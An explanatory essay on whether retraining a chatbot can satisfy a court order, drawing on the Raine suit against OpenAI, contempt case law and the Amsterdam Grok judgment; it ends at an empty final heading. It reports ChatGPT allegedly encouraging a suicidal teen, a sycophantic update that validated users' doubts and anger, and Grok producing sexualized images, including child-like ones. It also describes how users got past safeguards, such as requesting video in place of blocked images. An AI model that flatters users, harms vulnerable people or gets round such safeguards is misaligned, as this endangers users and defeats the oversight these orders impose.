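# Can fine-tuning reliably deliver a safety fix that a court has ordered?

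## Background: court orders, trained models and the ways to change them

A court that finds a product harmful can order its maker to change it. A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. To fix a chatbot, its maker usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whether fine-tuning can satisfy such an order depends partly on the law and partly on how language models work.

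Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after their son Adam took his own life in April 2025, aged 16. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the parents ask for an injunction that would make OpenAI verify users' ages, end conversations automatically when suicide methods come up, submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and establish "hard-coded refusals for self-harm and suicide method inquiries that cannot be circumvented". If the judge granted all of it, and OpenAI then retrained the model, measured far fewer bad replies and told the court that the matter was settled, would OpenAI have done what the judge ordered?

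OpenAI has done such retraining without a court order. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% before the retraining. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. But the result still falls short of a refusal that nobody can circumvent.

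Other plaintiffs have asked for similar orders. One woman has asked a court to make OpenAI stop providing therapy through ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction on the ground that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Courts have begun to grant some requests like these, and a court in Amsterdam did so in a case about the chatbot Grok.

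### Orders, settlements and their enforcement

Merriam-Webster defines an injunction as a court order that commands or forbids an act. In examples collected by the US Federal Judicial Center, a Norwegian court forbade the development of three oil and gas fields, and a Spanish court ordered the protection of water sources that a livestock company had polluted. Some injunctions last only while the case runs. Countries have different rules on when a court may issue an injunction and how much proof it needs.

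A party that disobeys a court order risks contempt, the court's finding that it broke the order. According to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, the consequence is a penalty for contempt or monetary damages.

Many disputes end in a settlement before a judge decides who was right. A party that thinks the other has broken an ordinary settlement must file a new lawsuit for breach of contract. A consent decree is a settlement that the court adopts as its own order, so a party that thinks it has been broken can file a motion for contempt in the same court. The US Justice Department makes this distinction in its rules for cases against state and local governments.

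Consent decrees often come with a monitor, an independent person or team that checks whether the party is doing what it promised. Many examples involve American police departments. In Chicago, a federal judge must approve the monitor, who measures the police department's progress against the decree's requirements and reports to the judge (Chicago Police Department, *Consent Decree*). In Minneapolis, the monitoring team also reports to the community (City of Minneapolis, *Consent decree explained*). The audits the Raines want would give someone much the same role in overseeing ChatGPT.

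### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one simple processing node in the model's network acts on another. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, contrasts models, which learn their tasks from data, with ordinary software, for which people write the instructions.

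Learning begins with pretraining, in which a text model practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions or trillions of examples. After each attempt, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made the correct token more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. If a user asks for something dangerous, a base model may simply continue the text in whatever way its training data make likely.

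Fine-tuning shapes how a model responds to people, and the part of it that aims at refusing or avoiding harmful outputs is safety training. One method uses examples: people write requests with the replies they want, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights until similar replies become probable. The other uses rewards: the model produces its own replies, people or an automatic grader score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its 2025 retraining, some of whom wrote ideal responses while others rated the model's.

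No line of code therefore holds a given behavior. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no one can find a particular piece of information in a model's weights and delete it like a database entry. The same is true of a habit of reply, so the Raines' "hard-coded refusals" have no literal counterpart in the weights. A programmer can hard-code a step outside the model, such as a rule that closes the conversation whenever a detector raises a flag, but that rule depends on the detector, which is often a learned model too.

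A model's output also involves chance. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete, so two people who type the same words may get different replies. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Safety training can make this product very small for a harmful reply, but does not normally make it zero. A developer can switch off the random draw and always take the most probable token, but a slightly different request may still produce a quite different reply.

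Even a low failure rate matters when a system handles many requests. The violation rate is the share of relevant requests that still produce the forbidden output. If it were one in 10,000, then 100,000 independent requests would produce ten violations on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or more than 99.99%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 such users each week. Whether ten violations would put the company in contempt depends on the legal standard that the order sets.

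### Where a fix can be made

A developer can change the training data, the weights, the instructions sent to the model with each request, the filters around the model, or the features of the product.

Changing the training data is the slowest method. The developer removes the offending material and trains a new model, repeating weeks or months of pretraining and all the later fine-tuning. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then the outcome is uncertain, because models generalize. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a new model can combine what it learned from the remaining data to produce text that resembles what the developer removed.

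Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights without repeating the pretraining. OpenAI publishes a model's safety results in a system card, and an addendum to the GPT-5 card compares the version of August 15, 2025 with the retrained version of October 3. The seven weeks between them give a rough idea of how long retraining takes, although work on the later version may have started before August. In May 2026 OpenAI described another update to its training for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, intended to help the model recognize warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation.

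Fine-tuning also needs a target behavior, which OpenAI sets out in a document called the Model Spec. The Raines' main grievance is that, as they allege, OpenAI changed this document in May 2024, dropping a rule that the model refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm and directing it to stay in the conversation instead. They consider the parental controls and other measures OpenAI announced after the lawsuit cosmetic unless the old rule returns. If they are right, OpenAI trained for the wrong behavior, and a better training method would only have produced that behavior more reliably. A court can correct this kind of fault by specifying the target behavior, but its order can't ensure that training achieves it.

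Restoring a model's earlier weights is much faster than training new ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, and by April 28 OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). But a rollback helps only if an earlier version behaved acceptably.

The same episode shows how fast a developer can change a model's instructions. A system prompt is text that the developer writes and the system silently adds to every user's request. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage and started the full rollback on Monday. However, the model may not follow such instructions, and Bogen and colleagues call them generally imprecise.

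Filters check a model's inputs or outputs and block what they recognize as forbidden. A developer can add a list of banned phrases in a day, but a filter that must catch a topic in any wording usually needs its own training, which takes longer. It will also miss some forbidden text and flag some harmless text. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a filter caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then out of a million messages it would catch 495 of the 500 with such signs and flag 9,995 others, so about one flag in twenty would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that its own measurements have to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

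A system that recognizes a sensitive message can send it to another model instead of blocking it. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that does this one message at a time, using a model that OpenAI considers better suited to such messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made the announcement, which is included in a later post by Willison (2025). For the user, the effect resembles that of retraining the model, but the original model's weights do not change.

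Product features such as age checks, parental controls, account blocks and break reminders determine who can use the chatbot and under what conditions. Some take longer to introduce than others. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still promising a fuller rollout of age checks for December. A feature introduced quickly can still work poorly. The Raines cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got past the parental controls in minutes.

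A company that has to act within days will therefore first use instructions, simple filters, a router if it already has a suitable second model, or a rollback. Fine-tuning takes weeks or a few months, and new pretraining takes longer still. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages, which the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This makes sense as protection, but it makes the effect of each safeguard harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that inadequate replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real use as it rolled out the retrained model and additional safeguards together, so a judge cannot tell from this figure how much the fine-tuning contributed. The rise from 77% to 91% on the test conversations is better evidence of the effect of fine-tuning, because OpenAI compared one version of the model with another.

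### Hosted and open-weight models

OpenAI can make changes in all five places because ChatGPT is a hosted service, which means the model runs on computers that the company controls. When OpenAI replaces the weights, every user of ChatGPT gets the replacement. Other firms also build their own products, such as customer service chatbots, on hosted models. Such a firm gets the model's behavior but not necessarily ChatGPT's filters and age checks, so an order about "ChatGPT" would cover different things from an order about the model inside it.

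The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them and train them further. The developer's filters, system prompt and account rules remain on its own servers, so someone who runs a copy elsewhere can do without them. Only the changes the developer made to the data and the weights before release are carried over to the copies, and even those changes are not secure, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again. A court could order the developer to take down the download or publish a corrected version, but neither would alter the copies already downloaded, which the developer cannot recall.

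A company that hosts its model can change it, so it cannot claim that it has no means to comply. Whether retraining counts as compliance is a separate question. If OpenAI told the judge in the Raines' case that it had fine-tuned the behavior away, the judge would need to know whether the fix changes the behavior, even in conversations unlike any the trainers thought of, and whether it will last through the next update and any further training. The judge would also need to know whether the company, the parents or a monitor reporting to the court could show that the fix had worked or failed.

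## What an order to stop a behavior demands

An order to stop a behavior can demand a result or an effort. Under a result standard, a company complies only if V = 0, where V is the number of forbidden replies while the order is in force. Under an effort standard, it complies by taking all reasonable steps to prevent forbidden replies, even if some still occur. A judge applying this standard examines the steps the company took and treats V only as evidence. A high V suggests that the company could have done more.

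Suppose OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT's model under a court order and the violation rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a month with 100,000 relevant requests, the model gives about ten forbidden replies instead of a hundred. Under a result standard, OpenAI has broken the order about ten times. Under an effort standard, it may have complied fully if a reasonable company would have done no more. But if OpenAI left out a cheap filter that would have caught eight of the ten, it fails under both standards. A company that does nothing can also meet a result standard by luck, if it gets no relevant requests that month.

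Courts rarely specify in an order whether the company must achieve a result or only make an effort. Most orders are worded in terms of results, stating that the company shall not do a certain thing. If a court makes any allowance for effort, it usually does so later, when the other side asks it to punish a breach. What an order demands therefore depends on both its wording and the rules of enforcement.

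### What an American injunction must contain, and whom it binds

In US federal courts, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains or requires, without referring to the complaint or any other document. The Raines sued in a California state court, which follows the state's own rules, but a federal judge would apply Rule 65(d) to a similar claim.

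An order to "make ChatGPT safe" would plainly fail. An order to return to the Model Spec of early 2024, which is close to what the Raines want, would probably fail too, unless the judge copied the old rule into the order. Even an order that names a product can be too vague. Linn (2022), writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, struck out one paragraph of an injunction against the company Topcon because it left unclear whether Topcon could keep using one of its software platforms. A ban on answering "inquiries about suicide methods" would also be unclear in some cases, such as when a student asks how a character in a novel died.

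Rule 65(d) also limits whom an order binds. It covers the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone in active concert with them, but only those who have actual notice of the order. In *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), a company that had won an injunction against a supplier wanted it to stop independent retailers from selling goods they had already bought from that supplier. The judge refused because the retailers were not parties, but added that a party cannot easily escape an injunction by passing its goods to someone the order does not bind. People who downloaded an open-weight model before an order against its developer are in much the same position as those retailers. The judge's warning about evasion would apply to a developer that, after the order, gave the weights to a friendly firm to publish.

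### From breach to contempt

A company that breaches a court order is not automatically in contempt. The main recent authority is the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Taggart v. Lorenzen. Bradley Taggart owned part of an Oregon company, and the company and his co-owners sued him. He went bankrupt before the trial, and a court discharged his debts, which barred his creditors from collecting them. His opponents later pursued him for legal fees anyway. The appeals court held that they were not in contempt because they believed in good faith that the discharge didn't cover the fees, even if that belief was unreasonable.

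The Supreme Court rejected both this test and strict liability, under which any violation would have been enough, according to Reed Smith's *US Supreme Court establishes objective no fair ground of doubt standard* (2019). It held that a court may find contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The vote was 9–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, 2019). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) restates the test as requiring that the party had no objectively reasonable basis for thinking its conduct lawful. Although the case concerned bankruptcy, the Court took the test from the general law of injunctions, where it dates to an 1885 patent case, which is why Fain's 2019 comment is titled *Taggart: an (Old) New Standard for Civil Contempt in Bankruptcy Court*.

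Under Taggart, a fair ground of doubt has to be about what the order forbids. If a judge orders OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving instructions for suicide, and ChatGPT describes how a historical figure died, OpenAI may well have a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covers that description. If ChatGPT gives instructions, OpenAI has no such ground, even if its engineers sincerely expected the retraining to work, because their mistake was about how the model would behave.

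A company whose forecast was wrong needs the defense of substantial compliance. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, defines civil contempt as disobeying a specific and definite order by failing to take all reasonable steps within one's power to comply. In the Dual-Deck antitrust litigation of 1993, it repeated that a few technical violations do not defeat the defense if the party has made every reasonable effort to comply. With this defense, an order to achieve a result comes close to an order to make every reasonable effort. But the defense fits some orders better than others. A late report to a monitor is a technical violation, but a judge could refuse to say the same of even one reply that tells a teenager how to kill himself, because that is the harm the order exists to prevent.

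Inability to comply is also a defense, but the party claiming it must produce evidence. In United States v. Rylander (1983), the tax authorities wanted the records of two companies, and a court ordered their president to hand them over. He said he didn't have them, then refused to answer questions about them. The Supreme Court agreed that a court should not hold someone in contempt for failing to do what he cannot now do, but it required Rylander to produce evidence of his inability and did not accept his silence as a substitute. An AI company that said no training method could remove a behavior would therefore have to produce its test results and training records, including those for methods it tried and abandoned.

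A party that finds an order unworkable can ask the court to change it. Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail (1992) set the test for changing consent decrees. A sheriff in Boston had agreed to a new jail with one prisoner to a cell, and when the number of prisoners rose, he asked to put two in some cells. The Supreme Court held that the party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that the proposed change suits the new circumstances. Ordinarily, it can't rely on something it foresaw when it agreed to the decree. Every developer knows that a language model fails at some low rate, so a company that agreed to an absolute ban would struggle to use those failures as grounds for changing it. It would have a better case if a new kind of attack appeared that nobody had foreseen when the parties signed.

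### Napster and the demand for zero

Napster is the closest precedent for a company that almost eliminates a violation and then asks whether that's enough. Its service indexed the music files on its users' computers and let them copy the files directly from each other. Record companies sued it for copyright infringement in 1999. In July 2000 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered Napster to stop the sharing of any music the plaintiffs held the copyright to. In its request for a stay, Napster argued that it could not tell which files those were, and that it could avoid contempt only by blocking all music, including music that people were free to share.

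The appeals court sent the order back to be narrowed. The new version required the plaintiffs to list each work with its title, its artist and at least one file name found on the system, and required Napster to search its index continually and block files that contained the listed works (Beezer, 2002, *A&M Records v. Napster*). The judge held hearings on compliance and appointed a technical advisor. Napster argued that its duty was too vague under Rule 65(d), but lost because searching an index for listed works is a specific task.

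In a compliance report, Napster (2001) said it had blocked about 87,000 pairs of artist and song title in little more than two weeks. The plaintiffs accused it of "almost willful disobedience". An effort standard invites such disputes because the judge has to decide how hard a company has tried. The filter did have a defect, however. It compared names, and users got round it by renaming their files.

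In July 2001 Napster disabled file transfers while it installed a better filter, which recognized the sound of a recording instead of its name. On July 11 it asked to switch the transfers back on. Citing the hearing transcript, Lessig (2004) reports in *Free Culture* that the new filter blocked 99.4% of the infringing material the plaintiffs had identified. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* gives the same figure, and Napster (2001) put it at over 99% in its July 11 statement. The appeals court's opinion contains no percentage.

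Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, also said that music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, an error rate of 0.02%, according to Stereophile. This is consistent with the 99.4% figure because the denominators differ. A filter that blocks 99.4% of the identified material misses six in every thousand files it should catch. The 0.02% is a share of all files, most of which the filter had no reason to block. AI companies can also report failures as a share of all messages. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to one in ten of the roughly 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, OpenAI could truthfully report a failure in one message out of 20,000.

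Judge Patel kept Napster's file transfers shut down. "The standard is, to get it down to zero," she told the company, though she also spoke of making "every effort" to do so. Lessig reads this as requiring a result that no file-sharing system could achieve. Napster argued the same on appeal, but Judge Beezer, writing for the appeals court, read Patel's words more narrowly. He wrote that the standard applied only to works the plaintiffs had listed, and that it meant Napster "must do everything feasible" to block them. Patel had found that Napster could still improve its filter, so the appeals court upheld the shutdown.

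Napster is therefore weaker support for requiring literally zero failures than it may seem. The appeals court noted that the filter had not stopped all infringement of the listed works, but it never had to decide what should happen to a company that had done everything feasible and still missed 0.6%. The case is much stronger support for a judge's power to keep a service off while its maker fixes it. Judge Patel did this without finding anyone in contempt, and the appeals court treated it as ordinary supervision of an injunction. It also confirmed that she could require a different kind of filter in response to new facts. An AI company that reported a 99.4% success rate after fine-tuning should therefore expect a judge to ask what else it could add, and whether it could switch the feature off until it had done so.

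### When a changed product still violates the order

A retrained model is a changed product, and so is its successor. The fullest treatment of changed products in American law is the Federal Circuit's decision in *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corp.* (2011). A jury found that eight models of EchoStar's satellite television receivers infringed TiVo's patent on digital video recorders. The judge ordered EchoStar to stop selling those receivers and any others that were "only colorably different", meaning different in appearance but not in substance. The order also required EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the receivers that its customers already had.

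Rather than disable anything, EchoStar wrote new recording software, which it believed did not infringe, and sent it to the receivers. By its own account, 15 engineers spent 8,000 hours on the redesign over a year. EchoStar also got a favorable opinion from a patent law firm and accepted a worse product to avoid the patent. The trial judge found it in contempt of both parts of the order and imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million.

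Judge Alan Lourie wrote for the majority that EchoStar's diligence was no defense, though a judge may consider it when setting the penalty. That seems harsher than the Ninth Circuit's rule on substantial compliance. The facts explain some of the difference, because EchoStar left the recording function running in every receiver, which was more than a few technical violations.

On the ban on sales, the court set out a new test:

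1. Take the features that the plaintiff relied on to prove infringement at trial, and compare them with the features that replaced them.
2. If the difference is significant, the product is more than colorably different. There is no contempt, and the plaintiff must bring a new case even if the new product also infringes.
3. If the difference is not significant, the plaintiff must still prove that the changed product infringes.

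The plaintiff has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the new product isn't significantly different from the old one and that it still infringes. EchoStar's old software looked for codes that marked the start of each video frame, and its new software estimated the position of a frame from statistics. The trial judge hadn't compared the two methods, so the Federal Circuit sent this part of the case back to him.

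This test is hard to apply to language models. Engineers could name the part of EchoStar's software that had changed, but fine-tuning may alter nearly every weight in a model by a small amount, so comparing weights would not show which changes matter. A judge would have to compare behavior instead, which makes the steps of the test hard to separate. A retrained model that gives the forbidden replies as often as before is not significantly different, and one that never gives them complies with the order. A model that gives them a tenth as often is harder to judge. Its maker would call that a significant difference and demand a new trial. The plaintiffs would answer that the order forbids a kind of reply, whichever weights produce it. If the order is worded that way, the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument.

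The wording matters even more for successor models. Adam Raine talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default model before his parents sued. TiVo sued in 2004, and its injunction took effect in 2008. At that pace, an order that named one model would take effect after most users had moved on to another. An order about ChatGPT's replies would cover whatever model produced them, including one that OpenAI trained from scratch. An order about every future OpenAI product would cover even more, but the company could challenge it as too vague or too broad.

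EchoStar lost on the order to disable, which listed eight receivers by model number and required EchoStar to disable "all" recording in them. The majority therefore held that replacing the software was not compliance, even if the new software was lawful. EchoStar said the order was ambiguous. Lourie answered that it should then have appealed or asked the judge what he meant, and that a party that decides such a question for itself acts at its own risk. Dyk, writing for the five dissenting judges, thought that the order allowed redesigns and that it was wrong to punish anyone for breaking an unclear order. The Supreme Court's later decision in Taggart supports his general point about unclear orders, but it leaves open what happens to a party that could have asked the court for clarification but didn't. *Federal Circuit Provides New Rules for Post Injunction Contempt Proceedings* (Gibbons Law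 Alert, 2011) reports that the parties settled soon after the ruling and that EchoStar agreed to pay $500 million.

If a judge orders a company to switch a feature off, the company therefore does not comply by retraining the model behind it, however well the retraining works. It has to go back to the judge before it can retrain the model instead of switching the feature off.

### Germany, the Netherlands and the EU

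European courts ask similar questions but take effort into account at a different stage. Courts in Munich and Amsterdam have already issued orders against AI companies.

In Germany, section 890 of the code of civil procedure governs orders to refrain from an act. If a court has given a warning first, it can punish each violation with a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. German courts hold that such an order also covers acts that share the characteristic core of the one found unlawful. A developer that trained its model to refuse only the requests quoted in the judgment would therefore still violate the order if a slightly different request drew out the same content. The order would generally cover successor models too, because it prohibits the act regardless of which version of the software performs it.

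A German order is strictly worded and wide in reach, but the fine is partly a punishment, so the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1966 that a court may impose it only on a party at fault. Negligence is enough to establish fault. A company has to do what is possible and reasonable to prevent further violations, which includes supervising its staff and checking that its measures work. Diligence can therefore prevent the fine altogether, whereas in TiVo it could only reduce the penalty.

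Dutch judges usually attach a penalty payment to an order. If the losing party breaks the order, it automatically owes the winner a fixed sum for each violation or each day of violation, often up to a maximum. Under article 611d of the Dutch code of civil procedure, the judge who set the penalty can lift, suspend or reduce it if the party is permanently or temporarily unable to comply, in full or in part. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets this rule for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, in effect set an effort standard in 1986, when it held that compliance is impossible if it would be unreasonable to demand more effort and care than the party has already shown. The judge cannot, however, cancel sums that fell due before compliance became impossible.

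EU law forbids courts to make a company that hosts users' content monitor everything it stores for them. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post about her and any others like it. The Court of Justice held that a national court may still order a host to remove identical posts and "equivalent" ones whose message is essentially unchanged. The order must specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the insult, so that the host can search by automated means and doesn't have to assess each post itself.

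An AI developer may not be able to claim this protection. Facebook stored a user's comment, but a chatbot composes its own replies, and it's doubtful that a company counts as a host of text its own system produced. The distinction is still useful, because software can look for a known false statement about a named person even if the wording around it changes. Whether a long conversation has encouraged someone to harm himself is a matter of judgment, and a specification that a judge could write into an order would miss many such conversations.

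### Can a model ever obey an absolute ban?

A developer facing a result standard could argue that it is asking for the impossible:

1. The order forbids a model ever to give a certain kind of reply.
2. The model draws its replies at random from probabilities that it computes.
3. No known training method makes the probability of a forbidden reply exactly zero for every possible request.
4. Over a large enough number of requests, at least one forbidden reply is therefore almost certain.
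5. So the developer cannot obey the order.
6. A court should not hold anyone in contempt for failing to do what cannot be done.
7. Therefore a court should not hold the developer in contempt for an occasional forbidden reply.

Premise 2 matters less than it seems, because even with random sampling turned off, some requests may still produce forbidden replies, and nobody can test every request beforehand to find them.

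Premise 4 needs a condition. If pᵢ is the probability of a forbidden reply to request i, and the replies are independent, then the chance of no violation is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. This product tends to zero if the probabilities add up to infinity, as they do when the violation rate stays constant. A developer that kept improving its model could keep the sum finite. Suppose the model is expected to give ten forbidden replies in the first month, and the developer halves that number every month. The expected total is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, and the chance of no violation is roughly e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. So the premise still holds in practice, even for a developer that improves its model indefinitely.

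The weak step is the move from 4 to 5. The developer cannot both offer the model to millions of people and guarantee that it never gives a forbidden reply, but the order demands only the guarantee. The developer can therefore obey by withdrawing the model, or the feature that causes the trouble. Both sides in Napster saw this. Cohen told the judge that "you'll never get to a zero". CBS News' *Napster Still Offline* quotes Russell Frackman, a lawyer for the record industry, as saying afterwards that it was "not enough to say we're trying and it can't be done". The service stayed offline. Rylander supports the same conclusion, since a company that can still turn off its servers will struggle to show that it is unable to comply.

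How much a company must give up to stop a behavior depends on whether it can switch that behavior off separately. It can switch off an image generator and leave the rest of a chatbot running. It cannot do the same for conversations about suicide, which can grow out of a question about homework. It would have to rely on a detector that misses some of them, exclude a whole group of users, or close the service. A ban that a company can obey only by closing down also takes away the lawful uses of its service. Lessig made this objection about Napster: "Zero tolerance means zero p2p" (p2p, or peer-to-peer, is the direct sharing of files between users). This is a serious argument against issuing such an order, but in American law it is a poor defense for breaking one, because the time to contest an injunction's breadth is when the judge issues it. Napster appealed the first order against it, succeeded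 in part, and got a narrower order.

In Germany and the Netherlands, the argument can still count during enforcement, but as a question of whether the company could reasonably have been expected to withdraw the feature. A judge might well decide that it could not if the forbidden reply were a misquoted song lyric. But if the reply gave a method of suicide, leaving the feature on after a known failure could itself be the negligence that German law requires for a fine.

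Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. A developer ordered to make sure that no copy ever gives a certain reply therefore cannot comply, and it could prove this under Rylander. It would be in a much worse position if it had published the weights after learning of the order, because judges are reluctant to excuse an inability that a party caused itself.

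## Orders already made against AI systems, and how the fixes fared

Courts in Hamburg, Amsterdam and Munich have ordered companies to stop AI systems from producing certain images or statements. In Amsterdam and Munich, the company argued that it had already fixed the problem, so the judges had to decide whether to believe it. All three courts ruled in interim proceedings, where a judge decides quickly and provisionally and a party generally only has to show that its case is plausible.

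### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it through its app, on grok.com, or on the social network X, where it has an account that replies to posts. On or around December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted there. The facts that follow come from the Amsterdam District Court's judgment (2026), unless another source is cited.

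The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that in 11 days Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images that ended up on X, or roughly 190 a minute, and that 23,338 of them appeared to depict children. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle restates the second figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The center's own claim is weaker, because the figure is an estimate and the center judged ages by appearance.

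xAI and X responded in stages. On January 4, 2026, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualized images of children, which included filters that reject certain kinds of request. Around January 9 it limited image generation to paying users. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on the network could no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted such a video on X. The announcement had been about edited images, and the newspaper got its result by asking for video. On January 20, according to its lawyers, xAI tightened the restrictions on images of real people worldwide.

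Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sent a formal demand on February 4 and at first got no answer. It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It sued xAI, the American company X Corp., and XIUC, the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

The companies' lawyers replied on March 6 that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed users to make intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. When the two sides met on March 9, Offlimits said its tests had shown the opposite but gave no details. The lawyers asked for the accounts, exact prompts, dates and results so that xAI could investigate and add safeguards if necessary. Later that day, Offlimits used Grok and a photograph to make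 a video that put a real person in a sexual context. On March 11, the day before the hearing, it sent the lawyers its examples and wrote that both free and paid accounts could still produce illegal images.

### Why the judge doubted the safeguards

Judge E.A. Messer began with what the parties agreed on. xAI said it also wanted to prevent these images from being made. The parties disagreed about whether xAI was doing enough, and whether a court order was needed to make it do what it said it was already doing.

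xAI had told the court that its new safeguards made it impossible for Grok to answer requests for sexual images of children. It had also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge found that these two positions did not fit together. xAI could have avoided the contradiction by claiming less, for example that its safeguards stopped 99.9% of such requests, and by submitting test results to support the figure. But it would then have admitted that Grok still produced some forbidden images, and Offlimits was asking for an order that it produce none. Any company that relies on training or filters will face the same choice between a claim it cannot support and a claim that concedes the plaintiff's point.

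The judge also noticed that xAI's list of places where the safeguards applied included Grok inside X and the chatbot on grok.com, but apparently not the standalone app. xAI gave no reason for the omission. If xAI had fine-tuned a single model that served all three, the change would have reached the app as well, so the omission suggests that xAI had instead added filters to some services and not others. It could also mean that the app ran a different model, or that the lawyers had drafted their letter carelessly.

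The video hurt xAI's case most. xAI did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether the person in the photograph consented. The judge provisionally held that the video violated that person's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that Grok therefore plausibly still made such images possible. One video cannot show how often Grok failed, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a company's claim that something cannot happen. The judge required Offlimits to show only justified doubts (*gerechtvaardigde twijfels* in the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) about whether the safeguards worked.

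xAI answered with a test of its own. It ran Offlimits' prompts again on Grok inside X, and Grok refused them. The judge considered this insufficient to remove the doubts and did not explain at length, but there are good reasons for that conclusion. Because of the chance in a model's output, a prompt that succeeded one time in five would still meet three refusals in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). xAI also knew the prompts before it ran them. Nothing suggests that it blocked those particular prompts in the meantime, but a rerun cannot rule this out. And the result it reported concerned only one of the routes to Grok.

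xAI had even less evidence about images of children. It said that it had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because the law prohibits this. The judge held that a company that has not run such tests cannot categorically assert that such images are impossible. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard on a developer that loses the most direct evidence it could have produced because it obeys the law. Offlimits submitted images of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14, one of them clearly sexualized but without explicit nudity. The judge did not decide whether that image was illegal, but held that it showed how far users could push Grok, which was enough to raise doubt. xAI could not lawfully have tested for the forbidden images directly, but it could have limited its claims to what its other tests supported.

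xAI's remaining argument was about responsibility. It said that users make the images and Grok is their tool. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that it also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for the acts of malicious users. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. An injunction did not require a finding that xAI was itself liable for them.

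### What the Amsterdam order requires

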